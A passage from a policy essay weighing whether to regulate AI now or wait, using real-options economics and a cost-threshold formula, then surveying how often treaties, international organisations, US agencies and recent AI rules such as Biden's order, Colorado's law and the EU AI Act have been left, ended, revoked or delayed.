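He also considers a government that can cut emissions by any amount, where each further ton costs more to cut than the last. If the first ton costs $4,000, waiting is better by $68 million. If it costs $1,000, acting now is better by $76 million, because the government would want to cut substantially whatever it learned. Ball's case for disclosure rules is similar. If the rules would help in almost any future, a government gains little by waiting to learn which one will happen.

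In another model, the government can adopt the policy at any time but can never reverse it, and the cost of the damage changes unpredictably. With Pindyck's main figures, the government should wait until the policy's expected benefits are more than twice its cost, so uncertainty can justify a lot of patience. But the model leaves out the risk that a sudden catastrophe makes it too late to act while the government is waiting.

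### The good news principle

Pindyck shows that the advantage of waiting can grow even when the worst case gets worse. Suppose the damage will turn out to be either nothing or $40 a ton, instead of $10 or $30, so the average is still $20. Delay still saves $1.330 billion, but the gain from acting now falls to $0.824 billion, so the advantage of waiting grows from $87 million to $506 million.

Waiting ten years changes what the government does afterwards only if the news is good, meaning the damage proves low. If the damage proves high, the government adopts the policy whether or not it waited. If the damage proves low, a government that waited saves the cost of the policy, while one that acted early regrets having paid it. Wider uncertainty means the damage could prove lower still, which increases that regret. Pindyck calls this a "good news principle".

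The principle assumes that the average harm stays fixed. If people discover that the worst case is worse than they thought and nothing else changes, the average rises and the case for acting gets stronger. The principle also assumes that the government can still adopt the policy after bad news. That is reasonable for a pollutant that builds up over decades, but with advanced AI, the bad news might be the catastrophe that the policy was meant to prevent.

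Economists using these methods have disagreed even about slow-moving problems. Some years before 2008, the climate economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer found that a ten-year delay in cutting greenhouse gases would cost very little. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) reports that in realistic climate models the damage from delay usually outweighs the value of waiting, which favours introducing a carbon tax soon. Climate economists can at least base their figures on measurements of gases and temperatures, while there is nothing similar to measure for loss of control of AI.

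### A simple version for AI

A short formula can still show what someone has to believe in order to favour acting now. The one below is an illustration, and none of the economists above proposed it. It uses five quantities:

- p is the chance that the danger is real.
- q is the chance that, if it is real, it strikes during the wait.
- D is the loss if it strikes.
- K is the full cost of the policy.
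- f is the share of K that the government recovers if it drops the policy.

A government that acts now pays K. If the danger turns out not to be real, it drops the policy and recovers fK, so it has wasted (1−f)K. A government that waits pays nothing if the danger isn't real. If the danger is real, it either suffers D during the wait or learns the truth in time and pays K then. Acting now has the lower expected cost when

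pq(D − K) > (1 − p)(1 − f)K.

The left side is the expected loss from being caught unprepared, and the right side is the expected waste from an unnecessary policy. The formula assumes that the policy works completely, that everyone knows the truth after the wait, and that a loss counts the same whenever it happens.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the danger is real and, if it is, a 20% chance that it strikes during the wait. If the government can recover none of the policy's cost, acting now is better only if the catastrophe would cost more than 46 times as much as the policy. If it can recover 90%, that threshold falls to 5.5 times. The table gives the threshold for other probabilities.

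| Chance the danger is real | Chance it strikes during the wait, if real | Nothing recoverable | Half recoverable | 90% recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 6 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 20% | 46 | 23.5 | 5.5 |
| 10% | 2% | 451 | 226 | 46 |
| 1% | 20% | 496 | 248.5 | 50.5 |

People who agree about how dangerous AI is can still disagree about when to act, because halving q has the same effect on the left side as halving p. If q is zero, the left side is zero and acting now can never be better than waiting. This is the extreme case of Pindyck's good news principle.

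If a small testing office costs $1 billion, then even at the highest multiple in the table, acting now makes sense for any catastrophe that would do more than $496 billion of damage. The end of civilisation would do far more. This assumes that the office would prevent the catastrophe, which an office without powers could not do alone.

A long halt to AI development is much harder to justify. Suppose a halt would last ten years, and AI would otherwise have prevented half of all deaths in that time. At Bostrom's figure of 62 million deaths a year, the halt would lead to about 310 million deaths that AI would have prevented. With the 10% and 20% chances above, and no way to lift the halt early, the danger would have to threaten more than 14 billion lives to justify a halt now. About 8 billion people are alive, so on these numbers it would be better to wait before imposing a halt, even if the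 danger is extinction.

The answer changes if the government can lift the halt after two years when it learns that the danger isn't real. That would avoid 80% of the deaths, so acting now would be better if the danger threatened more than about 3.1 billion lives, and extinction would kill far more than that. If AI would have prevented only a tenth of deaths instead of half, acting now would be better even if nobody could lift the halt early. Counting future generations as well would make D much higher. So a critic who fears that a pause would become permanent and a supporter who trusts governments to lift it can agree about the danger from AI and still reach opposite conclusions.

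### Where the formula breaks down

A government that waits may lose the power to act. Suppose there is a one in four chance that AI companies have become too powerful to restrain by the time the government learns the danger is real, and that the danger then strikes. With the earlier figures, this raises the chance of being caught unprepared from 20% to 40%, and the multiple for a policy that can't be reversed falls from 46 to 23.5.

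Some people will still not know the truth after the wait. If nobody ever learned anything, there would be no reason to delay the decision. A policy that could prevent a real danger would be worth adopting immediately if the danger would otherwise strike eventually and D were more than ten times K. The prospect of learning raises the required ratio of D to K from 10 to 46. The formula also assumes that people learn equally fast whether or not the policy is in force. If people learn about AI mainly by building and using it, a halt could keep them from finding out that the halt was unnecessary.

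A policy may also fail. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) treats regulation as a kind of technology with its own harms, and warns that companies may evade rules or that the rules may provoke a backlash. If a policy has only a one in ten chance of preventing the catastrophe, whether the government adopts it now or later, the multiples become ten times as large. A treaty that can't be reversed would then be justified only if the catastrophe were at least 460 times as costly as the treaty. This is a serious problem for a ban that countries could easily cheat on, and a smaller one for an inexpensive measure.

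The formula is least helpful when the institution could itself cause a catastrophe, because the answer then depends on small probabilities that nobody can estimate precisely enough. Bostrom, for example, fears that enforcing a pause might push the world towards totalitarianism. If the policy was certain to do as much harm as the disaster it was meant to prevent, K would equal D and acting now could never be better than waiting. With the earlier figures, acting now instead of waiting lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by two percentage points. If the policy brought more than about a 2.2% chance of an equally terrible and permanent tyranny, it would be better to wait, even if the policy had no other downside.

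People also disagree widely about p, including the AI researchers in the survey that Scher and colleagues cite, and no calculation can make up for not knowing it. Lowering p from 10% to 1% multiplies the required loss roughly tenfold. This may not change the answer for a light, easily reversed measure, but it often will for a burdensome one that governments might never lift.

### Precautions can be irreversible too

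The 1992 Rio Declaration, a UN statement on the environment, says that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The same reasoning supports early action on AI. But Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, objects that such principles often address irreversible losses on only one side of a decision, when decision-makers often face them on both. For example, a country that cuts its use of fossil fuels may build nuclear power stations, which bring irreversible risks of their own, and companies cannot recover the money they spend on cleaner equipment.

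American judges have had to weigh one irreversible harm against another in environmental cases. Some courts used to presume that environmental damage was irreparable, and would normally stop a project that broke environmental law unless stopping it would also do irreparable harm. For instance, blocking a logging road might prevent foresters from removing diseased trees, and the infection could spread through the forest. The Supreme Court later rejected the presumption and told judges to weigh the harms on both sides.

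Sunstein, a legal scholar, warns against using the word "irreversible" too loosely. In one sense every decision is irreversible, since nobody can get back an afternoon spent playing tennis. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent too, but nobody needs a special principle to prevent it. Both sides of the debate over AI regulation therefore need to show how bad a loss would be and how hard it would be to repair. It isn't enough for supporters to say that AI is irreversible or for opponents to say that agencies last.

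He thinks one side can outweigh the other. On climate change, for example, he thinks the permanent damage from warming justifies the sunk costs of deeper emissions cuts. He quotes the judge Richard Posner, who describes modest cuts now as buying an option to slow warming more cheaply later. Hiring AI testers early, as Winter and Bullock propose, would buy a similar option.

Some losses are also hard to put on a single scale. Sunstein argues that when a species dies out, people lose something that money can't replace, even though they wouldn't pay an unlimited amount to save it. The same is true of a patient's life or a society's control over its own future. The formula for AI has to measure all of these in the same units to compare them. Legislators still have to decide how many delayed cures to accept in exchange for a lower risk of losing control, and they can't settle that by calling one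 of the losses irreversible.

Finally, the idea of option value assumes that flexibility is good, but Sunstein points out that people sometimes choose to give it up. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens. MIRI's draft treaty is hard to leave for a similar reason, since countries may later be tempted to withdraw.

Making a treaty hard to leave can be worthwhile. Suppose a treaty that is easy to leave has a 50% chance of preventing a catastrophe, and 90% of its cost can be recovered if the danger turns out not to be real. A treaty that is hard to leave has a 90% chance, but none of its cost can be recovered. If there is a 10% chance that the danger is real and will eventually strike unless a treaty prevents it, a government should prefer the hard-to-leave treaty when the catastrophe would do damage worth more than about 20 times the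 treaty's cost. Below that, the easy exit is worth more than the extra protection. This comparison assumes that making the treaty harder to leave makes it much more likely to work. If it adds only five percentage points instead of 40, the damage would have to be about 160 times the treaty's cost.

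## How hard treaties, international bodies and agencies have been to undo

A government that can drop a policy and recover most of what it spent can reasonably adopt it early, even on weak evidence. Critics of new AI institutions expect that nobody will drop them. Researchers have counted how often states leave treaties, international organisations close and American agencies end. Their results range from almost never to more often than not, largely because the researchers define an ending differently.

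### Leaving a treaty or an organisation

*Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) counts 1,547 notices by which states left multilateral treaties registered with the UN between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 decisions to join, or about one exit for every twenty. The count excludes threats to leave, notices withdrawn before they took effect, and treaties with no exit clause. States had left only 191 of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945, or 3.5%, so a few treaties account for a large share of the exits. Older treaties lose members more often, and at least one state had left 14% of the treaties from 1945–49.

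Many of these exits were administrative. Under some labour and shipping agreements, a state that joins the revised version automatically leaves the old one, and Helfer counts this the same way as leaving in anger. States therefore abandon their commitments less than 5% of the time.

A determined government may be able to leave a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization (WHO) in the early years of the Cold War. All of them came back within a few years, and the organisations treated their absences as pauses in membership.

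A separate count in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) covers 534 organisations that states created by treaty, with a secretariat and regular meetings. It records 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide, and the rate has not risen recently. The count relies mainly on news reports, so it may miss some quiet departures from obscure bodies.

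Governments carry out few of their threats to leave international bodies, about 10% by some calculations. But a threat can work without an exit, as it did in 2018, when President Trump threatened to take the United States out of the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs and dropped the threat before the waiting period ended. About half of the states that do leave return later. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, under President Reagan and returned in 2003. It left again in 2018, returned in 2023 and will leave for a third time on 31 December 2026.

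Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also found that states are no more likely to leave organisations with strong enforcement powers than to leave others. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants an AI body with inspectors, but governments may give strong powers only to organisations they already expect to stay in.

Most international organisations survive a member's departure. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) doubted that withdrawals generally end them, though the risk rises when a founding member leaves. A treaty between the United States and China to limit AI would be unusually vulnerable to withdrawal, because it could hardly continue if either country left.

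### When the organisation itself ends

Governments founded 561 international organisations between 1815 and 2005, and 218 of them (39%) had ended by 2015, according to *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018). Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them ended within twenty years. The average leaves out the organisations that survived, so it doesn't mean that a new one will probably last only 23 years. Of the 24 organisations founded before 1900, 11 were still working in 2015.

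Eilstrup-Sangiovanni counts an organisation as dead if its treaty expired, its members dissolved it, it merged into another, a substantially different successor replaced it, or it showed no activity for ten years. Expiry was the rarest, with four cases. Successors replaced 61 organisations and another 40 merged, so in nearly half of the deaths another organisation probably carried on at least part of the work. Excluding those cases, about a fifth of the 561 organisations ended outright. The overall death rate of 39% is the better guide to whether governments can replace a badly designed structure. The lower figure is more relevant to the fear that governments never stop regulating something together once they start.

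International organisations have tended to end in waves. A quarter of those in existence ended in the 1930s and 29% in the 1940s, compared with 5% in the 1980s and 18% in the 1990s, after the Cold War. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's follow-up, *What Kills International Organizations?*, identifies outside shocks as a leading cause. An organisation may therefore outlast its usefulness in quiet decades, and a war may end it whether or not it is doing any good. *The Death of Major International Organizations* finds that major organisations end at a much lower rate than minor ones, although 21 have ended since 1815. A world AI regulator would presumably be a major organisation.

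Some organisations stay open but achieve little. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined 70 organisations that aimed to create free trade among their members between 1948 and 2013. She classed about 52% as alive, 10% as dead and 38% as zombies, which still exist and may hold meetings but make no visible progress. She counted an organisation as a zombie in any year when its members traded less with each other than a standard economic model predicted from the size of their economies, the distance between them and similar factors.

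This is a rough test, because members may trade little for reasons that no secretariat could change. An organisation can also fail at its original task and succeed at another, as the Economic Community of West African States did when it never freed much trade but became an effective peacekeeper. Gray has since proposed comparing an organisation's meetings and activities with its own past record, and treats a change of purpose as a separate category.

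Gray thinks an organisation's vitality depends heavily on whether it can recruit good staff and let them act. The Caribbean trade organisation CARICOM had trouble filling senior posts at its headquarters in Georgetown, Guyana, as the city became poorer and more violent. An AI agency would find recruiting even harder, because AI companies can pay far more than governments. If the agency became a zombie, still operating but achieving little, it would be at most a nuisance to AI companies, so critics of regulation would have little to fear. People who wanted protection from dangerous AI would have more reason to worry, because governments could point to the agency as proof that someone was dealing with the problem.

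### Why two counts of American agencies disagree

The belief that government agencies live forever owes a lot to the political scientist Herbert Kaufman. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) reports that in 1976 he compared the American federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973 and found that only 15% of the earlier group had disappeared. In *The Politics of Agency Termination*, Lewis (2002) followed 426 agencies created from 1946 onwards and found that 251 were gone by the end of 1997. He gives this as 62%, but 251 out of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

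Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of agencies. Kaufman's sample left out agencies created after 1923 and closed before 1973, including most of the short-lived bodies of the Depression and the Second World War. The agencies he studied had already survived until 1923, and many carried out core functions of the state. All of them were inside executive departments, and such agencies may be less likely to be closed than independent ones. Kaufman admitted that his sample favoured survivors.

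The two also differ in what they count as an ending. Lewis counts an agency as terminated if it either disappeared with all its functions or changed its name, location and functions while its staff and some of its work carried on elsewhere. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it created a Surface Transportation Board to do the remaining work. Lewis accepts that the federal government rarely gives up an activity after legislating to take it on. So his figures show that agencies can end, but not that the government stops regulating when they do. A critic who fears a permanent AI regulator can accept his figures and still expect AI companies to answer to some regulator indefinitely.

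Boin and colleagues studied 63 bodies that President Franklin Roosevelt's administration set up between 1933 and 1936. Counting mergers and splits as endings, only 16 still existed in 2007, and more than half had lasted twelve years or less. The Democrats who created these bodies, rather than their political opponents, abolished most of them.

Political opposition matters more in Lewis's sample. He estimates that when one party creates an agency while controlling the White House and Congress, and the other party later controls both, the agency's risk of closing in any year is more than three times what it would be if the first party still shared power. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis find that the risk is highest about five years after an agency starts work, when politicians have had time to learn what it does. If AI agencies follow the same pattern, the best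 chance to close a badly conceived one would come early.

How an agency begins also affects how long it lasts. Lewis found that agencies created by law are about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. Among the New Deal bodies, those that began with an executive or departmental order lasted 8.5 years on average, while the rest lasted 31.3. Bodies with a sunset clause lasted 21.6 years on average, compared with 29.8 for those without. This is weak evidence that sunset clauses work, since only eleven bodies had one and the averages count surviving bodies' years only up to 2007. Even if the whole difference is real, cutting an agency's average life by about eight years, to twenty-two, would do little for critics who expect AI to change every few months.

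### What survival cannot show

The International Telecommunication Union dates from 1865 and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures from 1875. Both outlived two world wars, and few people regard either as a mistake. Governments still need phone networks that connect across borders and an agreed length for the metre. An organisation's age can therefore be a sign of success rather than lock-in.

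Closures are just as hard to interpret. If a new majority closes an agency because the other party created it, we learn little from the closure about whether the agency worked. Organisations that close because of a war may have been useful until the war began. A high closure rate therefore doesn't prove that governments correct their mistakes, because they may be closing good bodies along with bad ones.

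Counts of treaties and agencies can't show which ones were errors, so the claim that institutions lock in errors has to rest on particular cases. Critics of regulation often cite the UN drug conventions, the Energy Charter Treaty and the American ban on supersonic flight over land. Each lasted for decades, but its defenders deny that it was simply a mistake.

### Coca, cannabis and psychedelics

The UN's 1961 drug convention required members to abolish the chewing of coca leaf within 25 years of its entry into force. People in the Andes have chewed coca for thousands of years, and Bolivia, which joined in 1976, came to see the ban as the work of outsiders who confused the leaf with cocaine. In 2009 Bolivia asked to delete the ban, but the United States and more than a dozen other countries objected. Bolivia then left the convention at the start of 2012 and rejoined about a year later, with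 a reservation that allows coca chewing in its territory. Fifteen countries objected, but it would have taken 62, a third of the members, to keep Bolivia out.

Bolivia had escaped the rule 36 years after accepting it, but other members remained bound. The objectors feared that more coca would lead to more cocaine. The International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors the drug treaties, argued that leaving a treaty to rejoin on better terms undermines the whole system. The Board's concern was reasonable, because if every member of an AI treaty could drop the clause it liked least by leaving for a year, the treaty might not restrain any of them, even if they all rejoined.

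The 1961 UN convention on narcotic drugs placed cannabis in its strictest category, alongside heroin. A UN commission removed it from that category only in December 2020, by 27 votes to 25, after the WHO's first full review of the drug under the treaty. A second convention, from 1971, restricts LSD, psilocybin (the active ingredient of magic mushrooms) and similar drugs to scientific and very limited medical use. The British psychopharmacologist David Nutt and others argue that the resulting licences, costs and stigma held back research into depression and addiction for decades.

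It is hard to say how much of this the treaties caused. Both conventions allow research, and national governments decided how burdensome to make the licences. Scientists resumed psychedelic trials in the 1990s under the same treaties, and in 2023 Australia let psychiatrists prescribe psilocybin and MDMA without any treaty amendment. Defenders of the controls also say that the early psychedelic trials were poor and that a drug's promoters should have to show it is safe and useful. The treaties probably did most harm by giving cautious officials a reason to leave national rules alone. If so, governments could have undone much of the damage themselves much earlier.

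The cannabis vote is the clearest case of a slow correction. The correction took 59 years, and the vote would have tied if one country had switched from yes to no. Cannabis also stayed under international control, in a less strict category.

### The Energy Charter Treaty's long tail

The Energy Charter Treaty, in force since 1998, lets foreign energy companies sue governments that damage their investments. Governments negotiated it to attract Western money to the former Soviet bloc. Many European governments and climate campaigners now think protecting coal, oil and gas this way was a mistake, because a country that closes a power station early may have to compensate the owner.

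A member can leave the Energy Charter Treaty with a year's notice, but the treaty protects investments made before the exit for another 20 years. Italy's exit took effect at the start of 2016. In 2017 a British oil company, Rockhopper, brought a claim under the treaty because Italy had refused it permission to drill near the coast. Arbitrators awarded the company €190 million in 2022. A review panel annulled the award in 2025, after Italy had spent eight years defending itself under a treaty it had left.

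France, Germany and Poland left the Energy Charter Treaty in 2023, and the European Union's exit took effect in June 2025. The treaty's terms still protect existing investments in the EU until 2045, almost half a century after it came into force. In 2024, 26 EU countries tried to limit this protection by declaring that investors from one of them cannot use the treaty to sue another. Arbitrators have often rejected that argument, and investors from outside the EU can still sue.

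The treaty's defenders argue that the 20 years are essential because a wind farm or power station takes decades to pay for itself, and nobody would build one if the government could withdraw its promises a year later. Renewable energy companies have also used the treaty heavily. Spain faced about fifty claims after it cut subsidies it had promised to solar and other renewable producers. Members have agreed on a reform that allows them to stop protecting fossil fuels, but several of the largest had already decided to leave by then.

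This is the strongest of the three cases for the critics, because the treaty itself makes the protection last, and a government can't end it by changing its mind. The protection also belongs to private companies, which have no reason to give it up. An AI treaty that only restrained companies would not create rights of this kind, but one that also promised them something in return, such as a guaranteed licence or a share of a joint project, might.

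### Fifty-two years without a sonic boom

In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States. Critics say the agency should have limited noise instead of speed. A noise limit would have given companies a reason to design quieter supersonic aircraft, whereas the ban applied no matter how quiet an aircraft was. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to repeal the ban within 180 days and to write a noise standard in its place.

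The Federal Aviation Administration had evidence that people disliked sonic booms when it banned civilian supersonic flight over the United States in 1973. It had flown supersonic jets over Oklahoma City several times a day for six months in 1964, and at the end about a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with the booms. Congress had already stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, mainly because of its cost and its effect on the environment. Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner, was free to cross the Atlantic from 1976 to 2003 but never recovered what the two governments had spent on developing it. It burned so much fuel that permission to fly at supersonic speed over the United States might not have saved it.

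The ban may have been right at first and become wrong later. In 2003 an American test flight showed that a reshaped aircraft makes a softer boom, and in January 2025 Boom Supersonic flew a small jet faster than sound without a boom reaching the ground. If the ban became a mistake around 2003, it was a mistake for about twenty of its fifty-two years.

No foreign government had to agree to the repeal, and one president could order it. The ban lasted because hardly anyone yet stood to gain from lifting it. Nobody had a quiet airliner ready to fly, so there were no workers who had built one and no passengers who missed it. Residents who disliked noise, by contrast, knew what they would lose from a repeal. This part of the case applies best to AI, because a ban on superintelligence would also have victims who didn't know what they had lost, such as patients who might have lived if someone had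 invented a drug. But people are unlikely to miss a product that nobody has built, whether or not banning it does harm, so the absence of complaints is poor evidence of a ban's effects.

### The exits of 2025 and 2026

The 1997 landmine convention lost no members in its first 26 years in force. In the summer of 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave, because they feared a Russian attack and wanted mines to defend their borders. Their exits took effect between 27 December 2025 and 20 February 2026. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that countries rarely follow one another out of an organisation, and that departures cluster in times of geopolitical turmoil, as these did.

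The five left with only six months' notice, but leaving couldn't reverse everything they had done to comply. Finland had destroyed about a million mines and now has to replace any it needs. Ukraine could not leave while at war, because a withdrawal by a country in an armed conflict takes effect only when the conflict ends. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the convention instead, which the convention doesn't provide for.

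The United States has withdrawn more often. In February 2025 President Trump ordered a review of every international organisation to which the country belonged (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, *Exit from International Organizations*, 2025). The United States left the WHO in January 2026, and the same month Trump announced plans to leave 66 international bodies, about half of them part of the UN. The change is smaller than that number suggests, because the United States belongs to about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations and only a handful of them are on the list, including one for tropical timber and another that studies lead and zinc. Most of the 66 are panels, programmes and other bodies that don't meet the definition used in the historical counts.

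For the United States, leaving a treaty may be harder to reverse than joining one, which is the opposite of the lock-in critics fear. The Constitution requires the consent of two-thirds of the Senate to join a treaty, but in practice presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate. If that practice applied to an AI treaty, one president could withdraw in months from a treaty that had taken years to ratify, and a successor who wanted to rejoin might need a two-thirds vote again.

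New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. The two arsenals, the world's largest, were then without treaty limits for the first time in more than half a century. The treaty came into force in 2011 and gave each side until February 2018 to get down to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. Inspections stopped during the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025 President Putin offered to respect the limits for another year if the United States did too, but the two governments reached no formal agreement.

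An expiry date is supposed to make governments reconsider whether they still need a rule. Here the date arrived when relations were too bad for anyone to negotiate a replacement. This should trouble people who want AI treaties to have expiry dates, because a limit on dangerous technology is hardest to renew when relations are bad, which is also when it is most valuable.

### Are security treaties too sticky or too fragile?

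A treaty to contain dangerous AI would be more like an arms control treaty than the postal union or a trade agreement. Security bodies appear fragile in Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data. Their yearly risk of ending outright is about 80% higher than that of economic organisations, though the difference is no longer statistically significant if successions and mergers count too. Security organisations tend to close without a replacement when a war or a change of alliances removes their purpose, while technical ones more often hand their work to a successor. Global organisations last longer than regional ones when all types of ending count, so a worldwide security body's global membership would favour its survival, but its security role would not.

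Helfer notes that arms control agreements usually let a member leave if it decides that extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. The United States used such clauses to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. Russia left the treaty that limited conventional forces in Europe in 2023. None of these agreements kept a major power in once it had decided it would be safer outside, so they give little support to the fear that a superpower could be trapped in an AI treaty by mistake.

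Worldwide bans on a type of weapon have lasted much better. No country has ever withdrawn from the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, which came into force in 1975 and 1997, and North Korea is the only country to have announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. But a country can break a treaty without leaving it, as the Soviet Union did when it joined the biological weapons convention and then secretly ran the largest germ weapons programme in history. The rarity of withdrawals therefore overstates how much these treaties restrain their members.

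The biological and chemical bans may also have lasted because most armies had little use for these weapons. Germs are hard to aim and slow to work, and gas is unreliable in the wind. Finland and its neighbours left the landmine convention when mines became useful to them again. Advanced AI looks much more like missiles than germs in this respect, since every major power expects to gain from it. A treaty between rivals is therefore more likely to collapse early than to prove too hard to undo, at least while each thinks the other might get ahead.

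Critics of AI treaties could still be right that the laws countries pass to carry them out are hard to undo. When a government joins a treaty, it sets up licensing offices, writes criminal penalties and trains inspectors, and none of these disappears automatically if the treaty fails. Countries that had obeyed the treaty could then keep restricting their own AI companies after the agreement that justified the limits had collapsed, while their rivals were free to continue.

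## What has happened to AI rules once made

Counts of old treaties and agencies are only indirect evidence of how AI rules will fare. The record of AI rules themselves goes back only to about 2023, but governments have already revoked, postponed or rewritten several of the best-known ones.

### Revoked in a list of 78

President Biden signed an executive order on the safe development of AI on 30 October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists 78 actions that Trump revoked together. The AI order is the 59th, between one on Covid vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. Trump's stated reasons are about diversity programmes, the border and climate policy, and don't mention AI. He had campaigned on repealing the AI order, so he included it deliberately, but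 he could revoke it without anyone working out which parts were worth keeping.

The reporting rule that fell with Biden's order would have required little more than an occasional email from about five companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed it in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), more than ten months after the order, and had not made it final. According to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the rule would have required quarterly reports and rested mainly on the order and on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence.

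Some conservatives objected to this use of the Defense Production Act. But Winter and Bullock write that the AI companies that would have had to report did not object to the basic idea. OpenAI and Anthropic asked only for changes to what they would report and how often, and for the government to keep the information secure. So a rule can disappear even when the companies it would bind are willing to accept it.

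Emergency powers have lasted longer. Biden's AI order had amended a 2015 order that declared a national emergency over malicious hacking. When Trump reported the revocation to Congress in March 2025, he confirmed that the emergency, by then almost ten years old, was still in effect. Three presidents in a row had found it useful, which fits the critics' fear that governments keep the powers they like. However, malicious hacking had also continued.

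### The Colorado law that never started

In 2024 Colorado passed a law to stop AI from discriminating in areas such as hiring and education. Companies that developed or used high-risk systems would have had a duty of care to prevent such discrimination. The law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but in August 2025 Governor Jared Polis signed a bill that delayed it to 30 June 2026, according to Government Technology. On 27 April 2026 a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*).

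Four days later, legislators introduced a replacement. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) records that it passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, and that Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law drops the duty of care. From January 2027, it requires companies to tell people when AI plays a significant part in decisions such as those about jobs, loans or housing. Anyone who gets a bad result can ask for an explanation, correct false data and request a human review. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) attributes the change to criticism from the federal government and Polis.

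The replacement took thirteen days from introduction to signature, but legislators had been trying to amend the law for two years and three sessions, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). Postponing the law was easier than correcting it because legislators had to agree only on a date, not on what the law should say instead. The lopsided votes suggest that by the end few of them wanted to keep the original, and the court order and the June deadline probably pushed them to settle. Colorado continued to regulate, though, just as a successor usually takes over the work of a closed American agency.

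### Europe's last-minute delay

The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with duties that begin in stages. Those for high-risk systems, including AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed changes on 19 November 2025, and they took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before that deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products.

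Eight months is quick for a law that needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the member governments, but it was almost too slow, because the deadline was removed only in the last week. A company that prepared on time had already spent money to meet it, although it may be able to use the same work later.

Although the amendment weakened parts of the Act, it also bans some further uses of AI, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against treating the amendment as a broad pause. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, lists the main changes as new deadlines, a clearer division of work among supervisors and further help with compliance. The Act still sorts AI systems by risk,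 so if that approach is a mistake, the amendment has delayed some of its effects without correcting it.

### Numbers and definitions that are hard to change

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model close to the best then available. Winter and Bullock report that DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for R1's base model. Had the bill become law, California's legislators would have had to pass another bill to lower the threshold, which would have taken many months if they could do it at all.

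This example is weaker than it looks. The $6 million excludes earlier experiments and DeepSeek's other spending leading up to that run. The law would have missed cheap models, but it would still have covered any developer that spent over $100 million. And because of the veto, nobody knows how fast legislators would have reacted.

Earlier versions of SB 1047 left the definition to a regulator, who could have updated it. Winter and Bullock think legislators added the cost threshold to reassure start-ups that the law would affect only very large businesses. A threshold that officials can't change also protects against the growth in scope that Hanson predicts. The demand for narrow rules therefore conflicts with the demand for rules that keep up with the technology.

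EU regulators can amend many of the AI Act's annexes, which contain details such as the list of high-risk uses, without new legislation. But "core definitional frameworks remain frozen", in a phrase that Winter and Bullock quote. For example, the strictest duties for general-purpose AI apply to models that pose a "systemic risk". The European AI Office has broad discretion over which models those are, but it can't decide to regulate companies instead of models. When a company modifies a model, it is often unclear whether the result counts as a new model, with all the duties that follow, or a new version of the old one.

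The 2026 amendment shows that legislators can reopen the Act, so "frozen" is a little strong. But they did so under intense pressure over a deadline that affected thousands of businesses. They are much less likely to spend eight months on a confusing definition that troubles a handful of AI developers.

### Licensing without a licensing law

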